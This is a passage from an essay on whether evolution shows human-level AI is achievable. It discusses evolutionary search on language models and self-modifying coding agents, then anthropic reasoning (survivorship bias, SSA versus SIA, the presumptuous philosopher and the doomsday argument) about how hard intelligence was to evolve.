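Some evidence suggests that a model's score depends on only a few combinations of its parameters, which would explain why 30 copies are enough to improve a model with billions of them. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites work showing that the fine-tuning landscape curves in only a few directions. In one extreme case from 2026, Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by adjusting 13 parameters. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need smaller populations, which would be very surprising if the search were building the ability itself.

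The search adds very little information to the model, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each score is the number of right answers to 200 questions, so it has 201 possible values and supplies less than 8 bits. With 30 copies per round and 500 rounds, numbers close to those Abdi and colleagues used, the search receives 15,000 scores, or at most about 14 kilobytes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 gigabytes, about 200,000 times as much. A few kilobytes can be enough to select among a model's existing habits, but they could hardly teach it language and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong answers has a similar limit.

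*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested the point directly by removing most of the search. Its program takes a trained model, makes a few thousand randomly altered copies, scores each one once and keeps the best 50. It answers a new question by taking a vote among those 50. No copy is used to make another, so there are no generations. With equal computation for training, the method mostly matched or beat PPO (an older form of reinforcement learning), GRPO and the evolution strategy on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70 percent in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

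The comparison slightly favors random guessing, because voting helps every method. When the other methods also used 50 votes, they reached about 79 percent on Countdown with the same model. A single best guess did much worse than 50 combined. Part of the improvement was also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from answers the original model had got right but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had previously got wrong.

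Random guessing works here, despite the billions of dimensions to search, because the models were already trained. When Gan and Isola tried the same procedure on untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. It also failed to improve a trained model with only about 100 million parameters. The share of random changes that improved a trained model grew with the model's size.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect with small networks that predict the next value of a curve. Without training, none of 1,000 random changes to the network brought it close to continuing a straight line. After training on several types of curve, some of the changes did. After training on straight lines alone, the network already predicted them almost perfectly, and no change could help. Training on varied examples had moved the network from a starting point far from any good answer to one with many nearby.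 Gradient descent did nearly all of the optimization needed to reach that point. The gains from random guessing also levelled off with more guesses and larger models, and they suggest that going further may again require a structured search.

### Letting a language model choose the mutations

When the search works on programs instead of parameters, a trained model can choose the changes. In Avida and AutoML-Zero the mutations were random, and most broke something or did nothing useful. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Lehman and colleagues (2023) with using language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. It is the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

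AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop:

1. **Set-up.** A person writes a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is the fitness function. The starting program is typically a simple one that works badly.
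2. **Selection.** The system picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. **Variation.** Language models read the prompt and write changes to the code.
4. **Testing.** The system compiles each new program, runs it and has the evaluator score it.
5. **Replacement.** Programs that work and rank near the top go into the database, and the loop starts again.

The database also has to prevent one successful program and its near-copies from filling the population. One way is to divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately. Another, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so long programs do not compete with short ones.

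*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists uses of AlphaEvolve in scheduling data-centre work, designing hardware circuits, speeding up matrix multiplication and finding new algorithms that are provably correct. Researchers have also used it to prove new limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

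New results in mathematics suggest that the loop does more than retrieve answers from the model's training data. Some evidence also suggests that the design of the search matters. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It also did better than two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matching settings and budgets. Those differences must come from how the systems organise the search and prompt the model. But all three systems depend on a model that can already program, so the comparison cannot show how the search would perform without one.

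Human experts also supply knowledge, in addition to the language model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months shaping their problems. They discovered constraints they had forgotten to state, and they kept revising the scoring until it led the system towards valid solutions. In effect they were building the fitness landscape by hand, as the Avida researchers had. That is much easier for a problem whose solutions a computer can check than for general intelligence.

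### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies evolutionary search to programs that write code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead.

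The search varies coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that lets it read files, run programs and edit its work. An agent produces a new agent by modifying that code, while the language model stays the same.

The system either adds each new agent to an archive or discards it. In every round it chooses parents from the archive, including agents from much earlier rounds, so the lines of descent form a branching tree. Like the populations in Avida, the archive can keep a weak agent that later leads to a better one.

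The machine improves its own programming tools, but its agents cannot change the human-written rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Any gain also builds on a language model that could already analyze a large program and generate sensible repairs.

Several successors relax these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs instead of by its own score alone. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents (2026) also lets the system edit its own self-modification procedure, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this brought improvements in more than one field. In all of these systems, a language model still proposes the changes.

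### Does borrowed knowledge count as a saving?

Variation and selection are clearly useful when added to a trained model. But most of these experiments, including OMNI-EPIC, depend on a model that learned from human writing, so they do not test whether a blind search could reach general intelligence from scratch.

A supporter of premise 5 can reasonably reply that the argument never required engineers to search as blindly as nature did. Turing expected the experimenter to think of suitable mutations, and Shulman and Bostrom counted on engineers to remove much of evolution's waste. On this view, a language model that proposes sensible changes is another, possibly very large, gain in efficiency. On the landscape where five bits had to change together, blind mutation needed about 3 × 10^10 trials. A proposer that suggested the right five changes once in a thousand attempts would need only about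 a thousand. That is a reduction of more than seven orders of magnitude, and premise 5 needs at least six.

The supporter can add that evolution, too, built on what came before, since mutations act on genomes that earlier selection has already shaped. Gan and Isola mention the Baldwin effect, an old idea in biology that evolution tends to find starting points from which an animal can quickly learn what it needs. They think training on a large body of text does something similar for a network.

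This is a good reason to expect progress in AI, but it gives less support to the argument from evolution. Evolution built on the results of its own earlier search, so estimates of what it required can at least try to include that earlier work. A language model learns from text that people wrote. Counting only the search's own trials leaves out the work of producing that text and the evolution of the people who wrote it.

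Because the language model's knowledge comes from people, success would also be weaker evidence for premise 2, the claim that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. A planet where intelligence had appeared by a freak accident would also have libraries, and a language model trained on them could suggest equally good mutations. Reaching human-level AI with such a system would show that engineers can build on what people already know, which supports premise 3 whether or not evolution was lucky.

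A more direct test would start with random parameters and give the search no human-written text to learn from. The 2017 experiments came fairly close. Their networks learned to walk and to play simple games with no earlier training, although people had designed the games and the scores. Gan and Isola's program failed with untrained networks, but this is less discouraging than it sounds because the program never uses a good guess as the starting point for the next one. Natural selection built on earlier successes for hundreds of millions of years, and no experiment with language models has tried anything comparable without human text.

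## Why our own existence is weak evidence

No experiment has yet shown that a blind search can produce general intelligence from simple beginnings. Premise 2, the claim that intelligence was non-hard for evolution, therefore still rests mostly on the one search we know succeeded. How strongly that single success supports the premise depends on how we came to observe it.

Suppose 1,024 investment funds open on the same day. None of the managers has any skill, each fund has an even chance of beating the market in any year, and a fund closes the first time it fails. After ten years about one fund is left, and its managers can truthfully advertise ten winning years in a row. An investor who picked that fund on opening day would be right to be impressed, because an unskilled fund has one chance in 1,024 of such a record. But an investor who looks only at funds that are still open learns nothing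 about skill from their records, since skilled and lucky survivors alike have perfect ones. (The number of survivors would be informative, but not to somebody who only ever sees one.)

This is survivorship bias. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* lists preserved trading records, along with fishing nets and mail surveys, as instruments that sample only part of what a researcher wants to study. It uses the term "observation selection effect" for a filter that remains even with perfect instruments, because somebody has to exist to make the observation.

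### How far the odds move

Suppose that one in 10 planets with life produces human-level intelligence in Shulman and Bostrom's Non-hard Intelligence scenario, and one in 10^1000 does in their Hard Intelligence scenario. Someone who starts with even odds between the two can apply Bayes's rule by multiplying those odds by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two scenarios.

| How Earth came to our attention | Chance of finding intelligence if Non-hard | Chance if Hard | Odds afterwards |
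|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody picked it at random from all planets with life | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10^1000 | 10^999 to 1 for Non-hard |
| It is the home of whoever is asking | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

In both scenarios, every civilisation that asks how intelligence arose lives on a planet where it did. Earth is therefore not a random sample of planets with life, and on this reading our existence does not change the odds. It would be extremely strong evidence only if we could treat Earth as a typical planet with life, as the top row does.

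A larger sample would not help. Bostrom (2013), in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning*, recalls the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, a large survey that predicted a comfortable defeat for Franklin Roosevelt shortly before he won by a landslide. The size of the survey could not make up for the way it sampled voters. Similarly, asking a thousand civilisations whether intelligence had evolved on their planets would produce a thousand yeses. (Finding out how far apart they lived would be much more useful.)

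The bottom row assumes that someone exists to ask the question even if intelligence is Hard. The observable universe has far fewer than 10^1000 planets. If it were all there is, Hard Intelligence would make it nearly certain that no civilisation ever existed, and even one civilisation would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. The assumption therefore holds at 1 in 10^1000 only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe. Some cosmologists take that possibility seriously, and Shulman and Bostrom note that in an infinite or sufficiently large and varied world, all possible observations are made somewhere.

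If one living planet in a trillion produced intelligence, a trillion living planets would be enough to expect a civilisation, and the visible universe could easily hold that many if life is common. Odds of one in a trillion would still be low enough to defeat the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

### What the objection removes

The objection removes the support for premise 2, which both versions of the argument need, but it does not show that premise 2 is false. Someone who gave the premise even odds for other reasons can keep those odds, and a different kind of evidence could still raise them.

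The survivorship-bias objection does not affect the weaker conclusion that human-level intelligence is physically possible and that some search process has reached it. That conclusion would hold even if human intelligence evolved by a freak accident.

The selection effect also applies to more than the evolution of humans from apes. Shulman and Bostrom list other things it might make seem easier or more common than they are: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, nervous systems, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics. If intelligence requires any of these, every observer will find it in their past, however unlikely it was. Nervous systems would be the serious case for a programmer if the first ones contained some trick that evolution almost never finds.

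### Paying for the failed planets

Ege Erdil, who made the sunlight estimate, pointed out that such estimates cover a single successful run. If only a fraction p of runs succeed, they have to be multiplied by 1/p. Our existence shows that p is not zero, but on the selection reading it puts no useful lower limit on p, and Erdil worried that this could make the whole estimate worthless.

The factor of 1/p is an average. With exactly 1/p independent runs, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about three times as many runs. The table below starts from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, then reduces it by ten orders of magnitude to allow for better engineering. The last column assumes chips a thousand times more efficient than the H100.

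| Runs that succeed | FLOP for a faithful rerun | FLOP after the savings | Share of the world's present electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10^42 | 10^32 | about 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^45 | 10^35 | about a year |
| 1 in a million | 10^47 | 10^37 | about 90 years |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^61 | 10^51 | about 10^16 years |

So even someone confident of saving ten orders of magnitude and of getting much better chips must also believe that the chance of success is at least roughly 1 in 10,000. Under Hard Intelligence, the chance is 1 in 10^1000, which is too small to include meaningfully in the table.

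Multiplying by 1/p is probably too pessimistic. The fraction p should reflect only the failures that a program would share, which leaves out meteor strikes. An engineer can also save progress, whereas evolution on one planet cannot build on progress made on another. If intelligence takes five unlikely steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per run, then p is 10^-15, and starting from scratch every time would take 10^15 runs on average. An engineer who stores a copy after each success and restarts from there would need only about 5,000 partial runs. But the engineer would have to recognise the right step when it happens, and storing copies saves nothing if a single step accounts for all the improbability.

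A commenter on Erdil's question pointed out that many separate short searches are a poor substitute for one long search, so the correction might be much smaller than 1/p if a single planet had more time. Erdil agreed that the correction would be smaller, but noted that p could be arbitrarily small, so even a correction that grows very slowly as p shrinks could be arbitrarily large.

### The fishing net and the firing squad

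All this assumes that a selection effect cancels the evidence, and philosophers have argued about that for decades, mostly in relation to physics rather than evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, many physicists think that life depends delicately on the constants of nature. For example, if the strong nuclear force were more than about 50 percent stronger, almost all the hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. Some people take the life-friendly values as evidence that somebody chose them. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that we could not have observed any other kind of universe, and the sceptic makes the same objection about evolution.

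The usual analogy for this objection is a fishing story from the astronomer Arthur Eddington (1939). Suppose you fish a pond with a net whose holes are too big to hold small fish. Any fish you catch will be large, whatever else lives in the pond, so you can't infer the size of the other fish from your catch.

The philosopher John Leslie gave a very different example in 1989. A firing squad of twelve marksmen shoots at you, and every bullet misses. If each marksman misses one time in ten when shooting to kill, the chance that all of them miss by accident is one in 10^12. If you had thought beforehand that the odds were a million to one against a plot to spare you, you should now think they are about a million to one in favour. You could not have observed your own death, but it would still be bizarre to say that your survival therefore needs no explanation.

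Sober held that the firing-squad survivor's observation is also subject to a selection effect. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, answers that this commits Sober to rejecting plainly correct inferences, and attributes the error to confusion about what background information to include when comparing probabilities. If the background includes "I am alive to observe this", survival has probability 1 whatever the marksmen intended, so it gives no evidence about their intentions. Weisberg would include only conditional facts, such as "if they had hit me, I would not be observing anything", which leave survival as improbable as before.

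Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, thinks that this whole dispute about what to put in the background is misguided. If everything about how the observation came about belongs there, then so does the fact that the net came up with a large fish in it, and no evidence could ever support anything. Kotzen would treat facts about the process of observation as ordinary evidence. With E for what you observed, I for the facts about how you came to observe it, and H for a hypothesis, the quantity to compare across hypotheses is

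P(E and I | H) = P(E | H and I) × P(I | H)

The last factor makes no difference for Eddington's pond, because your choice of net had nothing to do with which fish live there. It is decisive for the firing squad, because although you are certain to find yourself alive if you survive, the probability that you survive is 1 if the marksmen meant to miss and 10^-12 if they did not.

Kotzen also changes the fishing story. Suppose an assistant knows what is in the pond and hands you the wide-holed net only if most of the fish are large. The net still guarantees a large fish, but being handed it is good evidence that most of the fish in the pond are large. So a filter on what you can observe cancels the evidence only when the filter is independent of the hypotheses, and our existence is not independent of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

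This argument seems right to me, though limited, and it refutes the crude form of the objection, that nobody can learn anything from the fact that they are alive.

Leslie's firing-squad analogy does not settle the case of evolution. The survivor existed before the shooting and could have wondered in advance whether this particular squad would miss, whereas nobody was around four billion years ago to single out Earth.

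Kotzen replies to this, too, with an example in which doctors put the fertilised egg that will become you in a petri dish, then either store it carefully or throw it around the laboratory. Years later you learn about this. Your existence seems to be good evidence that they were careful, even though you did not exist as an observer beforehand. Kotzen adds that other people can certainly treat your existence as evidence, and it would be strange if you could not.

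The example has only one egg, but the hypotheses about evolution concern a vast number of planets. A closer analogy would have countless laboratories, either all careful or all careless, and so many eggs that some grow into adults in either case. One of these adults asks whether the laboratories were careful. If the evidence is that this particular egg survived, it strongly favours careful laboratories. If the evidence is only that some egg grew into somebody who asks, the odds don't change, because this would happen under either hypothesis. Kotzen's formula gives either answer, depending on what is included in I. For planets, the result is either 10^999 to 1 or no change in the odds, depending on the same choice.

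Kotzen acknowledges that hypotheses about many observers raise complex issues and does not try to resolve them. The wider dispute about fine-tuning also continues. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) considers five objections, including observation bias, and concludes that none of them removes the need for an explanation. Fumagalli points out that our existence already implied that the constants permit life, but physicists were surprised to discover how narrow the life-permitting range is. Supporters of the argument from evolution could look for a similar fact about life's history that our existence did not guarantee.

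How much evidence existence alone provides depends on whether "I exist" means that this observer exists or only that some observer does. The two best-known rules for such cases, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, lead to opposite conclusions about the countless laboratories.

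## Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Shulman and Bostrom introduce both rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a room, numbered from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 1,000, and knows how the experiment works. You find you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

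Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the set of actual observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely, because the coin is fair and there would be people in rooms either way. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads and has a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Seeing a low number therefore makes the odds 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.

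Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also take your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Before you see your number, tails would put 100 times as many people in your situation, so the odds start at 100 to 1 for tails. Your low number then shifts the odds by a factor of 100 towards heads, as it did under SSA, so the probability of heads is 1/2. You can reach the same answer more quickly by noticing that exactly ten people have low numbers whether the coin landed heads or tails.

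So the two rules give the same answer about the room number but different answers about what you should think before you see it. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) describes followers of SSA as starting from a view of the world that ignores their own existence, and then updating on which observer they are. For followers of SIA, the fact that they exist is already evidence. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives an example that makes this look natural. A radio show flips a coin and phones one number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, the odds are 100 to 1 for tails. Nobody disputes that, but the people in the directory existed before the show, and most of them got no call. Much of the disagreement is about whether it makes sense to think of yourself as one of many possible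 people who might never have existed.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, writes the rules as formulas, which are easier to apply to planets. For each hypothesis, let D be the number of observers who have the same evidence as you, and C the number of observers in the reference class. The weight of the hypothesis is then

- under SSA: prior probability × D / C
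- under SIA: prior probability × D

SIA multiplies the prior by C and the sampling step divides by C, so the reference class drops out, provided that it includes everyone who could have your evidence. (Strictly speaking, this is SSA and SIA combined, but most people now call the combination SIA.)

### From rooms to planets

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA does not change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom treat this as the formal version of the survivorship-bias objection.

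SSA does allow people to learn from facts that their existence did not guarantee. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers like us, and both seem equally likely. Earth has bats, and people could have evolved without them, so the odds become 100 to 1 that echolocation is common. A follower of SSA needs evidence of this kind to learn how hard intelligence was to evolve.

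SIA strongly favours the Non-hard scenario because it contains far more observers. If intelligence evolves on nearly every living planet in that scenario, it has 10^1000 times as many civilisations as Hard Intelligence, and its odds rise by the same factor. With the one-in-ten figure used earlier, the factor is 10^999. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

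### Why the number of planets matters

If there are few enough planets, Hard Intelligence predicts that nobody exists. The table compares success rates of one in ten and one in a trillion, starting from even odds. It uses the ordinary form of SSA, which rules out worlds without observers because nobody could find themselves in one.

| Living planets in the universe | Odds for one in ten under SSA | Odds for one in ten under SIA |
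|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^11 to 1 | 10^11 to 1 |
| 1 million | 10^6 to 1 | 10^11 to 1 |
| 1 trillion | 1.6 to 1 | 10^11 to 1 |
| 10^15 | 1 to 1 | 10^11 to 1 |

SSA compares the probability that at least one civilisation exists under each hypothesis. Once that probability is close to 1 under both, extra civilisations make no difference. SIA compares the expected number of civilisations, which differs between the hypotheses by the same factor however many planets there are. The two rules therefore give the same result for a universe with one living planet, but their results diverge as the number of living planets grows.

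Some versions of SSA take it as given that somebody exists, so they would leave the odds at 1 to 1 in every row. This is hard to defend, for the reason Kotzen gave about the firing squad.

Neal puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10^22. If every star had a living planet, the ordinary form of SSA would be neutral only among success rates of roughly 1 in 10^22 or higher. Anyone who defends a rate of 1 in 10^1000 must also assume a universe more than 10^978 times larger than the part we can see. This helps the argument from evolution only a little, because a rate of 1 in 10^22 would still add 22 orders of magnitude to the average computation needed to rerun evolution.

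### Late arrival and an empty sky

SIA counts only observers with our evidence, so it does not simply favour the easiest possible evolution. That evidence includes the fact that people appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence arose quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations but fewer that appeared as late as ours. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence typically takes several billion years and appears fairly often.

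The other awkward fact is that we see no aliens. If intelligence were common, somebody might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made themselves visible. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for the combination of barriers between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space. If the main barrier comes before intelligence, then intelligence was hard to evolve, but it could have been easy if the barrier comes later, perhaps because interstellar travel is impractical or civilisations destroy themselves.

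SIA strongly favours a late barrier, since a late barrier allows many more civilisations at our stage. According to Shulman and Bostrom, someone who started with only 0.1 percent confidence in explanations of this kind would end up preferring them to the idea that intelligence is extremely rare. This supports premise 2, the claim that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, but it is bad news for our future, because a late barrier would still lie ahead of us.

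Neal works out the trade-off in a simple model. Let p measure how readily planets produce observers like you when nobody interferes, and let k·p be the expected number of other species that would have interfered. The chance that you exist with your present memories is then proportional to

p × e^(−k·p)

When p is very small, doubling it nearly doubles this chance, so your existence counts heavily against extremely hard evolution. The chance is highest at p = 1/k, where one interfering species is expected, and then falls. Neal also considers a single step, such as the origin of multicellular life, whose average estimated chance is 0.111 before taking existence into account. Taking it into account raises the estimate to 0.137 if interference is impossible, but leaves it at 0.111 if the potential for interference is large. Neal assumed that p was uncertain by a factor of about 100,000, whereas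 somebody who takes Hard Intelligence seriously is uncertain by hundreds of orders of magnitude. For that person, the model still rules out the extreme cases.

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument proposes that if simulated brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might run so many simulations that simulated people with our experiences far outnumber unsimulated ones. Without SIA, one can reply that the argument's assumptions may be false, but under SIA even a small initial probability that they are true grows to near certainty, because they imply so many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom add that this would independently favour the feasibility of AI, since advanced AI would make very large simulated populations easier to produce. The philosopher Katja Grace had argued that SIA should instead make powerful AI less likely if a late filter stops civilisations from spreading and such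 AI would help them to spread. Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument probably makes this point irrelevant.

If most observers like us are simulated, additional civilisations would add few observers once civilisations are common enough to take over most of the resources for computing. Shulman and Bostrom therefore accept that, even under SIA, intelligence may be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

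That concession matters for premise 5, which is about computing power. Suppose a galaxy has 10^11 stars, one star in a hundred has a living planet, and one civilisation per galaxy is enough to claim the galaxy's resources. The success rate would then be one in a billion. On Cotra's figures, rerunning evolution until it succeeded would take 10^50 FLOP on average. Savings of ten orders of magnitude would reduce this to 10^40, which is still about 100,000 times more than the world's yearly electricity could support on much better chips. SIA can therefore give strong reason to reject a success rate of 1 in 10^1000 without showing that there would be enough computing power for the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

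### Presumptuous philosophers

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, two theories of the universe fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A follower of SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more likely. Almost no experiment favoring the second would change their mind, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is far greater than one in a trillion.

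Someone who uses SIA to reject Hard Intelligence treats biologists in much the same way, and with a far larger factor. Shulman says SIA's support is almost independent of the data and that accepting it requires a lot of "counterintuitive bullet-biting".

Neal replies that the story mixes disagreements about the size of the universe with disagreements about how densely observers occur in a universe of a given size. To illustrate the second kind, he uses Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, perhaps a tenth of it. The rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Under SIA, our existence makes the odds 10 to 1 against Marochnik's theory. If astronomers then find that the Sun is in the special region, the odds return to even. Under SSA, our existence doesn't change the odds, and the discovery makes them 10 to 1 in favour.

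To judge between them, Neal imagines a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun. These star-beings exist whichever theory is true. When they discover people on a planet next to them, they should count this against Marochnik's theory, because most stars would have no such planet if the theory were true. When they learn that the Sun is in the special region, they should return to even odds. Anyone would reason the same way about a fish found in an acidic lake, which is no evidence about whether the species lives only in acidic lakes. The star-beings reach the conclusions of SIA by ordinary reasoning, and it would be odd if people with the same evidence reached different ones.

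Neal grants that SSA can restore agreement if people and star-beings put each other in the same reference class. But then our conclusions about planets depend on the number of star-beings, which seems irrelevant.

Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ on density, so this reply applies directly to the choice between them. A star-being in the Sun would be right to take the appearance of humans as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. When theories differ on the size of the universe, Neal finds no comparable support for SIA, and he thinks nobody has a good basis for the prior probabilities anyway.

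Instead of either rule, Neal uses full non-indexical conditioning, in which you take into account everything you remember, but only as the fact that somebody with those memories exists. Each suitable planet has a tiny chance of producing such a person, so the chance that one exists grows in proportion to the number of suitable planets. The results usually match those of SIA, without needing a reference class, but they differ when the universe is so big that somebody with your exact memories almost certainly exists anyway. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stores one bit, there are about 10^(30 billion) possible sets of memories, so a universe could be large enough to produce civilisations even if Hard Intelligence is true, and still be far too small to contain two people with the same memories. In such a universe, Neal's method favours Non-hard Intelligence by the full factor.

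In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, Carlsmith (2021) defends SIA differently, arguing that the conclusion of the presumptuous philosopher case may be worth accepting. The argument starts from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, the probability of heads is 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

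Now suppose they wake her on both days however the coin lands. There are four equally likely situations, so each has probability 1/4. If she then learns that it is not the Tuesday after heads, three remain, and heads has probability 1/3. That seems to put her in the original puzzle. But the same reasoning applies if tails leads to a trillion awakenings instead of two, and then she should be almost certain of tails. Carlsmith argues that the presumptuous philosopher is this case restated as a scientific question, so anyone who accepts 1/3 has to explain why the reasoning should stop working when the numbers get large. Carlsmith does not fully accept SIA and would prefer a better theory, but doubts that anyone will find one that gives the attractive answers without the strange ones.

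Infinite universes are a harder problem for SIA. If you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies that you should be certain you live in one, but it gives no clear guidance about what that universe is like. Carlsmith imagines that God tosses a coin and presses a button once for heads or twice for tails, creating infinitely many copies of you with each press. He is unsure what SIA implies about how the coin landed.

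Hard and Non-hard Intelligence raise the same difficulty. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many people like us in both scenarios, so there is no ratio of 10^999 to apply. Counting people per galaxy restores the ratio, but that is an extra assumption. Full non-indexical conditioning also fails, because an infinite universe is certain to contain somebody with your memories. Neal suggests ignoring infinity for now. Carlsmith responds that expected utility theory and population ethics also break down over infinities, and people still find them useful. That is fair, but less reassuring when the hypothesis already requires an unimaginably large universe.

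### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem only with a suitable reference class, and nobody has a convincing way to choose one. In the coin toss, limiting the class to people who have already seen a low number would leave the probability of heads at 1/2 instead of 100/101.

The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. Suppose that the class includes every animal, and that animals are equally common under both scenarios. Intelligent beings then make up a share of the class about 10^999 times larger under Non-hard Intelligence, so finding yourself to be one of them is overwhelming evidence for it. SSA now gives the same verdict as SIA. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) notes that SSA generally behaves more like SIA as the reference class grows. SSA's neutrality between the scenarios, which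 supports the survivorship-bias objection, therefore depends on excluding animals such as worms. An obvious reason to exclude worms, that they cannot ask how they evolved, would also exclude human infants.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, where reasonable people also differ. Neal answers that a reference class, unlike a prior, does not express a belief about the world, so choosing one should not affect what anyone believes about the facts.

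SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* derives it from the assumption that you are equally likely to have any place in the order of human births. If there will be N humans in all, the chance of any particular place is 1/N. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Your place is 1,000 times more likely if there will be 200 billion humans than if there will be 200 trillion, so even odds between the two become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller number. The reasoning is the same as in the coin toss, with birth order in place of room numbers. SIA cancels the effect because it favours the larger number by the same factor.

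Some philosophers, including John Leslie, accept the doomsday argument, so they do not count it against SSA. Neal considers the argument absurd. Recent philosophy has not brought the sides much closer. Matthew Adelstein argued in the journal *Synthese* in 2024 that every alternative to SIA implies that the doomsday argument is sound and leads to even stranger conclusions. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that rationality does not settle what probability you should give to being one observer rather than another.

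### Bets instead of beliefs

Armstrong proposes asking what people should do instead of what probabilities they should assign. Suppose that every time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she loses £x on one coupon after heads and gains £(1 − x) on each of two coupons after tails.

- If she cares about the total, her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, or 1 − 3x/2. She should pay up to 67 pence, as if tails had probability 2/3.
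- If she cares about the average per awakening, it is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, or ½ − x. She should pay up to 50 pence, as if tails had probability 1/2.

She agrees in both cases that the coin was fair. Whether she bets like a follower of SIA or of SSA depends on how she values the results for her other awakenings. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* similarly argues that you should think of yourself as all your copies at once and rely on ordinary prior probabilities.

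For evolution, this means that a civilisation deciding whether to bet on Non-hard Intelligence has to consider how many others are making the same bet. If it wants the best total result across all of them, it should bet heavily on Non-hard Intelligence, because far more civilisations would win if it were true. Armstrong's approach also works in some infinite cases where both rules fail. But premise 2 is a claim about how evolution works, and someone asking whether AI is feasible wants to know what to believe as well as how to bet. Carlsmith similarly objects to replacing the question of what to believe with one about values and decisions.

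### If you are unsure which rule is right

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not severely weaken the argument from evolution, since SIA strongly supports premise 2 and SSA leaves it open to other evidence. If you are undecided between the two rules, you can average their results. Suppose you give each rule a 50 percent chance of being right, and you gave Non-hard Intelligence a 10 percent chance before considering your existence. SIA raises that to almost 100 percent and SSA leaves it at 10, so the average is about 55 percent. Even if you started at 1 percent, the average would be slightly above 50, because your confidence in SIA sets an approximate minimum.

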